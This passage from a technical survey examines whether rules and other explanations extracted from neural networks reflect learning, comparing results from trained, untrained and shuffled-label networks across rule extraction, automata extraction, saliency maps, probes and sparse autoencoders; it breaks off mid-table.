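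The adjustment is hard to apply to extracted rules because nobody knows how many candidates to count. When DeepRED grows a tree from a layer of 40 hidden units and 1,000 examples, the first split alone has up to 40 × 999 = 39,960 possible thresholds. By then, training has already searched many sets of weights, and the researcher may have tried several settings. Randomisation testing, another of Jensen and Cohen's remedies, avoids the problem because rerunning the whole procedure on shuffled labels repeats every comparison, so nobody has to count them.

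### Memorising random labels

An extraction algorithm can find these lucky rules only if the network has learned the coin tosses, which large networks can do. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues randomly relabelled the pictures in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. As Valle Pérez and colleagues recount, the networks did not take much longer to memorise the random labels than to learn the real ones. A network can therefore fit its training data perfectly without having found a real pattern in them.

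Valle Pérez and colleagues extended the experiment to three image collections, with 10,000 training images each, and randomised different shares of the labels. Their networks always reached zero training error, and their error on new images grew with the share of random labels. (A network can still pick up structure in the images themselves while it memorises their labels.)

Memorising may be harder for small networks. In the seven-input experiments, ordinary gradient descent often failed to reach zero error even after many thousands of steps, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a variant that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong.

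The rules extracted from a network that has memorised noise depend on how much of the input space the noise covers. Suppose first that the network has memorised coin tosses for all 1,024 combinations of ten symptoms. A six-condition term covers 16 combinations and is valid only if the network outputs "ill" for all of them. There are 13,440 such terms, so we expect only 13,440/2¹⁶ ≈ 0.2 of them to be valid, and practically no shorter ones. About 60 seven-condition terms should be valid, each covering eight combinations. The network outputs "ill" for about 512 combinations, so an exact DNF will usually amount to a list of special cases, with at least 512/8 = 64 terms, nearly all of them containing seven or more conditions.

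Liu and colleagues' algorithm kept only terms with at most three conditions in their experiments. An algorithm with that limit would find no valid terms in this network. Its output would be empty, which amounts to always predicting "healthy", and this would agree with the network on about half of the combinations.

Now suppose the network has memorised only the 64 patients, and the algorithm learns rules from the network's answers for those patients, as DeepRED does. The 3.75 lucky rules are then available. A few of them might cover 20 of the 32 patients labelled "ill", and the algorithm would need narrower terms, with four or more conditions, for the other 12. If it then prunes every term that covers fewer than five patients, it removes the narrow terms. This would leave perhaps three rules with three conditions each, all correct for every training patient they cover. Overall, they would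 agree with the labels on 52 of the 64 patients, or 81%.

Pruning also gives short rules when the pattern is real. Suppose that illness follows the rule "not C", but 15% of the labels are wrong. A network that memorises the labels of 800 patients memorises about 120 exceptions, and an exact description of the network must include them. Pruning removes the exceptions and leaves "not C", which is more accurate on new patients than the network. Towell and Shavlik explained the accuracy of their pruned rules in much the same way. But the three rules from the coin tosses look just as clean, and only accuracy on new patients distinguishes them from a real pattern.

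Stopping training early can have a similar effect. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence from Arpit and colleagues (2017) that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. A network stopped early may therefore not have learned the exceptions, so the extraction algorithm has none to prune. With purely random labels, the simple patterns the network learns first can only be accidents of the sample.

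### When neat rules count as evidence

A rule's readability is the weakest sign of learning, because it comes largely from the feature names. A rule about fever and rashes sounds medical whether it comes from a network trained on real diagnoses, one trained on shuffled labels, or one with random weights, since all three have the same input columns.

A close fit to the training labels is stronger evidence of a real pattern when there were fewer rules to choose from and more examples to fit. Liu and colleagues' mushroom rule is 99.7% accurate on 5,644 mushrooms, or about 17 errors. If the mushrooms had been labelled edible or poisonous by coin toss, a given rule would have about a 1 in 10¹⁶⁵⁰ chance of making so few errors. There are roughly 10¹⁹⁸ texts of 100 keyboard characters, including the mushroom rule and every other rule of that length. Even if the search had considered all of them,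 the chance of finding one this good would be below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰⁰. A rule this short that fits this many examples must reflect a real pattern in them, although finding it may not take a network, as C4.5's success with odour showed.

The calculation works because the rule is short and there are many examples. It fails for the 64 patients, who are too few, and for long rule sets, which can store each label separately.

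Short rules are weak evidence that a network has learned a real pattern if untrained copies of the network also give short rules, as untrained ReLU networks tend to, or if the algorithm prunes its rules or caps their length. They are stronger evidence if the same algorithm, with the same settings, extracts long rules from the untrained copies and short ones from the trained network, because training has then made the network's function simpler. The labels may still have been random, since a network that started with a complicated function could learn to always answer "healthy" if most of the shuffled labels were "healthy".

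## Have extracted rules been tested on untrained networks or networks trained on noise?

Researchers have run extraction methods on untrained networks, but mainly on recurrent ones, which process sequences such as sentences. The untrained networks already contained tidy clusters, and on one dataset a model extracted from them predicted almost as well as a trained network. A limited search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of feedforward extractors, such as Trepan and DeepRED, on untrained networks or on networks trained with shuffled labels.

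### From hidden states to machine states

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores what it has read in a vector of activations, the hidden state. At each step, it uses the same weights to compute the next state from the current state and the new symbol. An output unit can use the state to classify the string so far, for example by whether it follows a grammar.

A finite-state machine does the same job with a fixed list of states. A machine that accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state whenever it reads a 1, and accepts the string if it finishes in "even". Each transition is a readable rule, such as "if the state is even and the next symbol is 1, move to odd".

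*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way to get such a machine from a network.

1. Run the network on many strings and record every hidden state.
2. Sort the states into K clusters, each of which becomes a state of the machine.
3. For each cluster and symbol, count which cluster comes next, and keep only the most frequent transition.
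4. Merge redundant states with a standard algorithm that doesn't change which strings the machine accepts.

This procedure returns a machine no matter what the network has learned. A clustering algorithm can divide any cloud of points into K groups, and for each cluster, some next cluster is always the most frequent or tied for most frequent. If cluster 3 leads to cluster 5 in 51 cases and to cluster 8 in 49, the machine contains the same transition as if all 100 cases had led to cluster 5. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the clustering step on a simple task by treating every distinct hidden state as a state of the machine.

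### Kolen's two objections

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) gave two reasons to distrust these machines. One is that the points in a cluster may not stay together. Two states in a finite-state machine are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input. Kolen described a network with three state units and no inputs, which outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, which a clustering algorithm would normally treat as one state. After one step, the ball had stretched in one direction. At the seventh step, the points fell on both sides of the boundary between A and B for the first time. By the fiftieth, they had spread across the whole region where the network settles.

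A simpler system from the same paper shows how this would look to an observer. A number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and loses any whole-number part. The observer writes A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is higher. Both 0.4 and 0.6 are in region B, but 0.4 moves to 0.8, which is in C, and 0.6 moves to 0.2, which is in A. Someone who saw only the letters might conclude that what follows B is random, although the system is deterministic. Smaller regions only delay the problem, because two numbers that are 0.001 apart will be about 0.5 apart after nine steps.

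Kolen also objects that the choice of regions can change the apparent type of grammar. For example, an observer could watch a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, write r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. A wheel that turns once every 12 observations can give rrrrrrllllll over and over. Other speeds give longer or shorter runs, but the numbers of r's and l's in one turn never differ by more than one.

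To check this for wheels of every speed, a machine must be able to keep count of any number of r's. A finite-state machine can't do this because it has a fixed number of states. Adding a stack lets the machine store a token for each r and remove one for each l. Languages that need this kind of memory are called context-free.

If the observer divides the wheel into three regions, r, c and l, the same wheel gives rrrrccccllll. One stack is no longer enough to check the string, because matching the c's uses up the tokens needed to check the l's. The language is now context-sensitive, a more complex class, although the wheels turn as before.

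These examples prove that extraction can mislead, but they do not show how often it does so in networks trained on a task. The wheel example depends on pooling many wheels. A single wheel produces at most three kinds of turn with two regions and at most seven with three, and a finite-state machine can recognise such a short list. The class changes only for the whole collection, whereas people usually extract a machine from one network.

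Kolen considered clustering safer in feedforward networks. He argued that each layer is a homeomorphism, a continuous mapping with a continuous inverse, so inputs that start close together stay close. Some layers have no inverse, such as ReLU layers, which turn all negative sums into zero. But a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't stretch small differences indefinitely the way a recurrent network can. Kolen's argument is about whether clusters contain similar inputs, not whether training produced them, so feedforward extractors still need an untrained-network control.

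### Clusters without training

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, effectively ran an untrained-network control. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had trained a recurrent network to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small finite-state machine used in psychology experiments. They attributed the clusters in the network's hidden states to training, although their own 1988 report showed that, even before training, the states clustered by the most recent letter.

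Kolen drew a recurrent network's weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He used only two state units so that he could plot the states. He ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through this network. The states formed clumps, and a cluster diagram grouped the strings by their last two letters. Those two letters determine the state in the Reber grammar, so the clusters corresponded to states of the grammar even though the network was untrained. A second type of recurrent network, in which each letter has its own full set of weights, gave a similar result.

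Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery attributed to training recurrent networks is "a property independent of its training". He suggested that training adjusts how the output unit labels the clusters. Once the clusters exist, one can always construct an output function that labels them correctly.

He showed only one set of random weights for each type of network, and he plotted clusters instead of extracting a machine and scoring it. The Reber grammar also suits his explanation unusually well, because two letters are enough to identify the state. Even so, his result shows that clusters alone are not evidence of learning.

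### Why untrained states reflect recent symbols

Small weights shrink the differences between hidden states. Suppose a network has one state unit. At each step, the unit's value halves, then increases by 0.5 if the new symbol is 1. The table shows how two different starting states change as the network reads 0, 1, 1.

| Symbol read | First state | Second state | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
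| 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.725 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8625 | 0.0625 |

Any string that ends in 011 leaves the state between 0.75 and 0.875, and any string that ends in 111 leaves it between 0.875 and 1. These ranges are adjacent because the strings share their last two symbols. The most recent symbol determines the broad region, the one before it determines a smaller region inside that, and so on. A clustering algorithm will find these groups even though the weights are unrelated to any task.

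Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004), prove the general version. Suppose that each symbol multiplies the distance between any two states by at most C, where C is less than 1. After a network with N sigmoid units has read the same r symbols from two different starting states, those states are at most

Cʳ × √N

apart. Tiňo and colleagues used 16 units and drew the initial weights from between −0.5 and 0.5. A rough calculation for weights of this size gives a C of about 0.6, because the slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4. Two states can start up to 4 apart, but after ten shared symbols they are within about 0.02 of each other.

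Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén show in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* that a machine that reads only the last few symbols can approximate a recurrent network with small weights as closely as desired, provided the network's output doesn't change too abruptly with its state. Such a machine is called a Markov model, so they say that networks with small weights have a Markovian bias. This is the recurrent counterpart of the bias toward simple functions in untrained feedforward networks.

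In Kolen's 1993 network, differences between states grow, so clusters break apart. The networks in his other paper shrink these differences, so clusters hold together, but they may exist before training. Training can change a network so that it no longer shrinks differences, and some tasks require this change. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) notes that recurrent networks can implement any finite-state machine, but that networks with fixed random weights that shrink differences cannot implement every such machine.

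### Comparing predictions before and after training

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková used this bias to build a baseline. They ran a network on a training sequence, recorded its hidden states and sorted them into at most 300 clusters. Then they ran the sequence again and counted which symbol followed each cluster. If there are A possible symbols and symbol a followed cluster i on N(i, a) occasions, the predicted probability of a is

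P(a | i) = (1/A + N(i, a)) / (1 + total count for cluster i).

For example, suppose there are four symbols and the network visited a cluster nine times. If symbol 2 came next eight of those times, its predicted probability is (0.25 + 8) / 10 = 82.5%. Adding 1/A keeps the probability above zero for symbols that never followed the cluster.

They called the result a neural prediction machine. Unlike a finite-state machine, it uses the network's weights to move between states and replaces only the output, so it is less readable than a set of transition rules. But the same method works before and after training, so comparing the two results can show how much training contributed.

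One dataset contained 10,000 changes in the activity of a real laser behaving chaotically, coded as four symbols, with the last 2,000 kept for testing. The other was an artificial language with nested strings. The first half of each string contains 1s and 2s, and the second half mirrors it, with 3 for each 1 and 4 for each 2, as in 1243. Predicting the second half of a long string requires remembering the whole first half, which a Markov model with a short memory can't do.

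The score is the average of −log₄ of the probability given to the actual next symbol. A perfect score is 0, and giving all four symbols equal probability scores 1. The comparison included variable-length Markov models, which look further back only where this improves the prediction. Network results are averages over ten runs.

| Model | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
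| Machine extracted before training | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Machine extracted after training | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Best possible | unknown | 0.477 |

On the laser data, training made little difference. The scores of 0.17 and 0.14 correspond to typical probabilities of 79% and 82% for the symbol that came next. Someone who saw only the trained network's score might credit training with nearly all of it. On the nested strings, training closed about five-sixths of the gap between the untrained machine's score and the best possible score.

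The untrained machine still learns from data, because the counting step uses the real training sequence. The random network contributes only a memory of recent symbols, so the control measures how much the extraction procedure can achieve by itself. Tiňo and colleagues did not shuffle the sequence, so they did not test what training on noise would produce.

Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén recommend always comparing a trained recurrent network with two "null" models: a variable-length Markov model and a prediction machine extracted from the network before training. They say that if the trained network can't beat the machine extracted before training, there was no point in training it. They also criticise studies that compare networks only with fixed-length Markov models, because these are often weaker.

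A later comparison suggests that a regular pattern can be a sign of less learning. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) describes a method that finds recurring patterns in a network's hidden states and uses them as symbols. An untrained network's states followed a more regular pattern than a trained network's. The trained network had more distinct states, which the paper suggests helped it distinguish contexts that require different predictions.

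### Do machines from trained networks hold up?

To answer Kolen's 1993 objection, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple languages of 0s and 1s. Grammar 4, for example, allows any string without 000, and grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For each grammar, they trained ten networks with random initial hidden states and extracted a machine from each network for every K from 3 to 15, a total of 130 extractions per grammar.

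They counted an extraction as successful only if the machine classified every test string correctly. The success rate averaged 75%, ranging from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1. Some failures were inevitable because the smallest correct machine for grammar 3 has five states, so three or four clusters could never be enough. With larger values of K, the machines were much more accurate and varied less.

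This is good evidence that extraction can recover the right machine repeatedly. But it doesn't test Kolen's concern that nearby states may drift apart within one trained network. It also doesn't address his 1994 finding, because Wang and colleagues report no extraction from an untrained network.

Their results at different stages of training come closer to a control. For grammar 5, the machines were 67% accurate after 600 to 750 passes through the data, when the networks were still making many errors. From 800 passes on, both the networks and the machines were perfect. For grammar 6, the machines went from 50% to 100% accuracy when the networks learned the task. So the extraction algorithm didn't produce the right machine from every network.

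Those two grammars provide the clearest evidence. Wang and colleagues tested these machines on strings of length 200, and for the other five grammars, fewer than one in ten million random strings of that length follows the rule. Their test sets kept this proportion, so a machine that rejected every string would have scored almost 100% on those five. This imbalance also helps explain their finding that some incorrect machines classified long strings better than the networks they came from.

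*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) tests Kolen's concern more directly. It reports that when a network read a given symbol, all the points in a cluster led to states in a single cluster. The networks were trained with noise in their activations, which encourages such stability, so the result may not apply to networks trained without noise.

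*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) describes a method that doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance. It starts with a tree that has a separate state for each prefix of the sample strings. It then merges two states if the network gives the same answer for both and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. With 300 sample strings, the method found the correct machine for Tomita grammars 1 to 6 in every run. For grammar 7, it found the correct machine in three of five runs and averaged 99.62% accuracy. A method based on k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, reached 57.35% on the same grammar.

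The merging threshold still matters. For grammar 2, a loose threshold merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold gave a correct machine with many redundant states, which the final minimisation step removed.

Merrill and Tsilivis also compared networks after 2 and 20 passes through the training data. Both classified grammar 6 perfectly, but the method needed far fewer sample strings to extract a correct machine from the network trained for 20 passes. They suggest that further training pushes activations towards their extremes, so that hidden states with the same meaning become nearly identical.

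All the networks in that study were trained on real labels. A useful control for this method would combine the correct labels for the sample strings with hidden vectors from an untrained network. Merging states is an established way to learn grammars from labelled strings without a network, so the correct labels alone might be enough to recover some of the machines.

These successes also come from small languages and mostly simple networks. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that extraction worked less well on more complex grammars for most network types. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reviews evidence that accurate extraction is much harder from LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with extra units that control their memory.

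*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) reports almost perfect agreement between the extracted automata and the transformers for languages the transformers could learn. For languages they had learned poorly, agreement was still well above 50% in most cases. These results support only the claim that the automata match the transformers' behavior.

### The gap for feedforward networks

Without direct controls on feedforward extractors, it is unknown how often Trepan, DeepRED or ECLAIRE returns short, plausible rules from a network that has learned nothing. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* studies formal verification of rules, but verification can't measure this rate because it tests only whether a rule is true of the network.

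Some recent experiments use similar controls for other purposes. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tests whether a language model can work out a network's task from its weights. The test includes some untrained networks, and "untrained" is always an allowed answer.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) comes closer to rule extraction. The paper measures how much a feedforward network's pattern of active and inactive ReLU units reveals about an input's true class, including when the network was trained on permuted labels. In a network with three layers of five units, the pattern carried 1.949 bits of information about the class after normal training and 1.411 bits, or 72% as much, after training on permuted labels. The second network's accuracy was near chance, but its pattern was still informative because inputs of the same class were close together and tended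 to activate the same units.

Extractors that use activation patterns, such as NeuroLogic, could therefore find rules that separate the classes even in a network that has not learned to separate them. The networks trained on permuted labels had not learned those labels either, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a network that had memorised noise.

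## What have random controls shown for other explanations of neural networks?

Researchers have compared several other kinds of explanation on trained and random networks. The explanations often look equally convincing for both, and telling them apart usually takes a more specific measurement than the one commonly used. These results matter for extracted rules because there are no direct tests of methods that extract rules from feedforward networks. But each explanation method can go wrong in its own way, so not every result applies to extracted rules.

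### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that mattered most for a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time. They used Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. In the other test, they shuffled the labels on the digit and clothing pictures and trained new networks to fit more than 95% of the shuffled labels. In both tests, they compared the new maps with the original ones for the same images.

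Gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes back through the ReLU units, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. A doctor using it to find out what a network had learned from CT scans might get the same map from a network with random weights.

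Adebayo and colleagues tested two methods that multiply the gradient by the image, or approximately do so. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after they randomised many of the network's layers, because multiplying an image by random numbers leaves much of the image visible. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored, but fell to about zero when they were included. The sign shows whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, so the maps had lost much of their meaning although they still looked right. An edge detector, which finds sharp changes in an image without using any network, also produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

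Whether an explanation method passes the test depends partly on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version.

Extracted rules with high fidelity cannot fail in the way Guided Backpropagation did. Where two networks with yes/no outputs disagree, a set of rules can match only one of them. If the networks agree on a share *a* of inputs, the rules' fidelities to the two networks add up to at most 1 + *a*. Suppose a trained and a random network agree on half of all inputs. Rules with 95% fidelity to the trained network can have at most 55% fidelity to the random one, so a faithful extractor has to return different rules for it. A control that checks only whether the rules change would therefore be too easy to pass, because the random network's rules could be different but just as neat.

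### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's hidden activations. DeepRED's decision trees similarly predict the network's answer from its last hidden layer. If a probe is accurate, the activations may represent the property in a form that is easy to extract, or the probe may itself have learned to compute the property.

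Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Run" might always be an adjective, for example, and "green" always a preposition. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They then defined

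selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model widely used at the time. All figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

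The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one could also memorise most of the random tags. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

In a control task, unlike a shuffled-label null, memorising helps on the test data, because a word has the same random tag in training and test sentences. Memorising can also help extracted rules if a hospital's data contain several records for each patient, because the rules could score well on test records by picking out patients from the training set. One check is to give each patient a single random label for all their records, then retrain the network and extract the rules again. If the new rules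 predict the random labels of the test records, accuracy on those records is poor evidence for a medical rule.

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on this network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, although it predicted the real tags about equally well from both (96.3% and 96.6% accuracy). Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied on word identity in the untrained network, and that ELMo's second layer must have supplied other information about the tags, because word identity was harder to read from it.

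Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a language model's reasoning (copying it into another run) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, as the mushroom control shuffled edibility only among mushrooms with the same odour. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

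Selectivity is less useful for comparing different kinds of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It was 74.48% accurate on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags comes only from the probe. Similarly, for extracted rules, comparing one algorithm's real and null results is safer than ranking different algorithms by the gap between those results.

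### A language model with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested.

The paper repeats the joke with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. It takes 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averages BERT's vectors for the words in each sentence. Several principal components (the directions in which these averages vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this with some accuracy on sentences it had not been trained on.

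Luck can explain some of the correlations, since a few of many components will pass an uncorrected test by chance, but it does not easily explain success on new sentences. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the average of those vectors contains information about which words occur, and a sentence containing "awful" is probably negative. The probe may therefore have found a real pattern in film reviews. In that case, the claim about the data could be true even though the claim about what the network learned is false.

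The paper's appendix compares trained networks with 100 randomised versions. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the advantage over them grew in later layers. On identifying parts of speech in 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random networks. In the earlier test on the location of places, passing Pythia-160m's embeddings through random layers lowered R² from about 0.45 to 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

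The film-review result shows that guessing is the wrong baseline for a claim about learning. It doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment, since the words alone may reveal most of the answer.

How far this applies to extracted rules depends on whether the extraction algorithm uses the true labels. Trepan uses only the network's outputs, so it cannot learn which reviews are positive by querying a random network. NeuroLogic identifies the units that are active for each class, and could pick up information about the true classes if it groups examples by their labels. M-of-N could also do so, because it refits the network on the labels during extraction.

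### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each of another network's activation vectors as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. A language model usually writes a short description of each latent, such as "words about economic development", and a score measures how well the description predicts where the latent is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder learned from 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and used 32 latents at a time. The researchers compared five versions of each language model.

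| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

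Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B describe them. The same model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a piece of text were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained version and all three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. On most measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, the random versions were also closer to the trained one than to the noise control. In the smallest model, the random versions' descriptions scored lower than the trained version's, but this gap narrowed as model size increased.

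The trained and random models differed in how many different tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is low if a latent responds to a single token. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, while in the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. One latent from a random model responded to "Fest" in phrases such as "Comic Fest", a pattern that is easy to describe but requires no learning.

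High entropy isn't enough either, because the noise control had consistently high entropy and its latents were hard to describe. The trained models differed in that some of their latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve structure already in language. Most words are rare, so a text is a sparse mixture of many possible items, and multiplying it by random weights gives another sparse mixture of the same items. Their experiments on artificial data suggest that random layers may also make activations sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

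Heap and colleagues cite other studies that found clearer differences. In work by Bricken and colleagues, description scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. In work by Karvonen and colleagues, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The overlap therefore depends on the model and the data. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found something beyond what is in random networks, not that they find nothing more.

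This is the closest parallel to the problem with extracted rules, because random networks again produce pieces that people find easy to read. A measure like entropy might help for rules too. Many random units copy a single input, so one could count the rules that need several inputs and still predict new cases accurately, then compare the counts from the real and null runs.

### AND and OR interactions

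Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed explanations that are closer to logical rules. They describe a network's output for one input as a sum of the effects of interactions, each involving a particular set of features. An AND interaction has an effect only when all the features in its set are present, while an OR interaction has an effect when at least one is present.

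To calculate the interactions, we mask some of the input's features by replacing them with neutral values, such as averages, and record the output. Let v(T) be the output when only the features in set T are unmasked. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, the AND interaction for a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

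where |S| is the number of features in S. For two features this is v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none), the effect that A and B have together beyond their separate effects.

The formula gives a short description of the three-input network from the first section, which computes "(A and B) or (not C)". We start from the input A = B = C = 1 and mask a feature by setting it to 0. The output with everything masked is 1. The interaction is −1 for C alone, +1 for A, B and C together, and zero for every other combination. The output is therefore 1, minus 1 if C is present, plus 1 if all three are present, which is correct in all eight rows of the truth table.

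Ren and colleagues present a theorem that the interactions add up to the network's output however we mask the input. This holds for any network, trained or not. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ masked outputs and 2ⁿ interactions, counting the one for no features, so the interactions are the table of masked outputs in another form. Like a DNF, they can match a network perfectly without showing that it learned anything.

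The result also depends on which output we explain. Ren and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to that class. If we make our unit a sigmoid, its log-odds equal the weighted sum A + B − 2C + 0.5. The interactions are then 1 for A, 1 for B, −2 for C, and zero for every combination of features. The same weights give a three-way interaction if we explain the unit's decision instead.

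OR interactions can make an explanation shorter. "A or B" takes three AND effects (+1 for A, +1 for B and −1 for both together) but only one OR effect. The group's method therefore splits each output into an AND part and an OR part to minimise the total size of the effects. With ten features, there are 2,046 adjustable effects to match 1,023 outputs, so even if the outputs were random numbers, at least one optimal solution would have half or more of its effects equal to zero. A control for this method has to repeat the optimisation on the null networks, or sparsity produced by the optimisation will be attributed to the network.

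### Are the interactions learned?

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, note that interactions may be only a mathematical transformation of the network's output. They argue that if a network has learned concepts, a few interactions should explain each answer, the same ones should recur across inputs and across networks trained for the same task, and each should consistently favour a particular class. They report that networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes generally met these requirements.

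Each input had only about 20 to 80 salient interactions, meaning those larger than 5% of the largest one. An input with ten parts has 1,024 possible AND interactions, one for each set of parts. If the masked outputs were independent random numbers, a rough calculation suggests that well over half of these interactions would pass the threshold. The networks' functions were therefore far more orderly than noise, but an untrained network can be orderly too. For example, the log-odds of a single sigmoid unit with ten inputs have at most ten interactions apart from the constant, whatever its weights.

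A random unit would also meet two of the other requirements. If its weight for C happens to be −2, C has the same effect in every input that contains it and always favours the same class. Recurrence across networks is stronger evidence, because two sets of random weights will rarely give the same interactions. But two networks that memorised the same shuffled labels might share some interactions, especially if the data cover most of the possible inputs. Ruling this out would require comparing the overlap between networks trained on the real labels with the overlap between networks trained on the same shuffled labels.

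A network can fail Li and Zhang's requirements. In a few extreme cases, they found that the network collapsed into a simple linear model or did not learn concepts that recurred and separated the classes. One of their datasets is also close to a planted-rule test because it comes from noughts and crosses, where a completed line of three wins. The interactions they show for boards with a completed middle row or right-hand column usually had similar effects from one board to the next.

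Ren and colleagues followed image classifiers, a language model and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes from their untrained state through training. For images, the features were ten patches of each picture. They measured the total strength of the salient interactions of each order, where order is the number of features that interact. Before training, medium-order interactions dominated. Early training removed most medium- and high-order interactions and strengthened the low-order ones. Later, the networks learned interactions of increasingly high order, starting at about the time the gap between training and test loss began to widen. Ren and colleagues interpret the initial interactions as noise and the later high-order ones as a move towards overfitting.

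A calculation supports the first part of that interpretation. Suppose the 1,024 masked outputs for ten features were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. An AND interaction of order *k* adds and subtracts 2ᵏ of them, so its standard deviation would be 2^(k/2).

| Order | Number of sets | Standard deviation of each interaction | Sets × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
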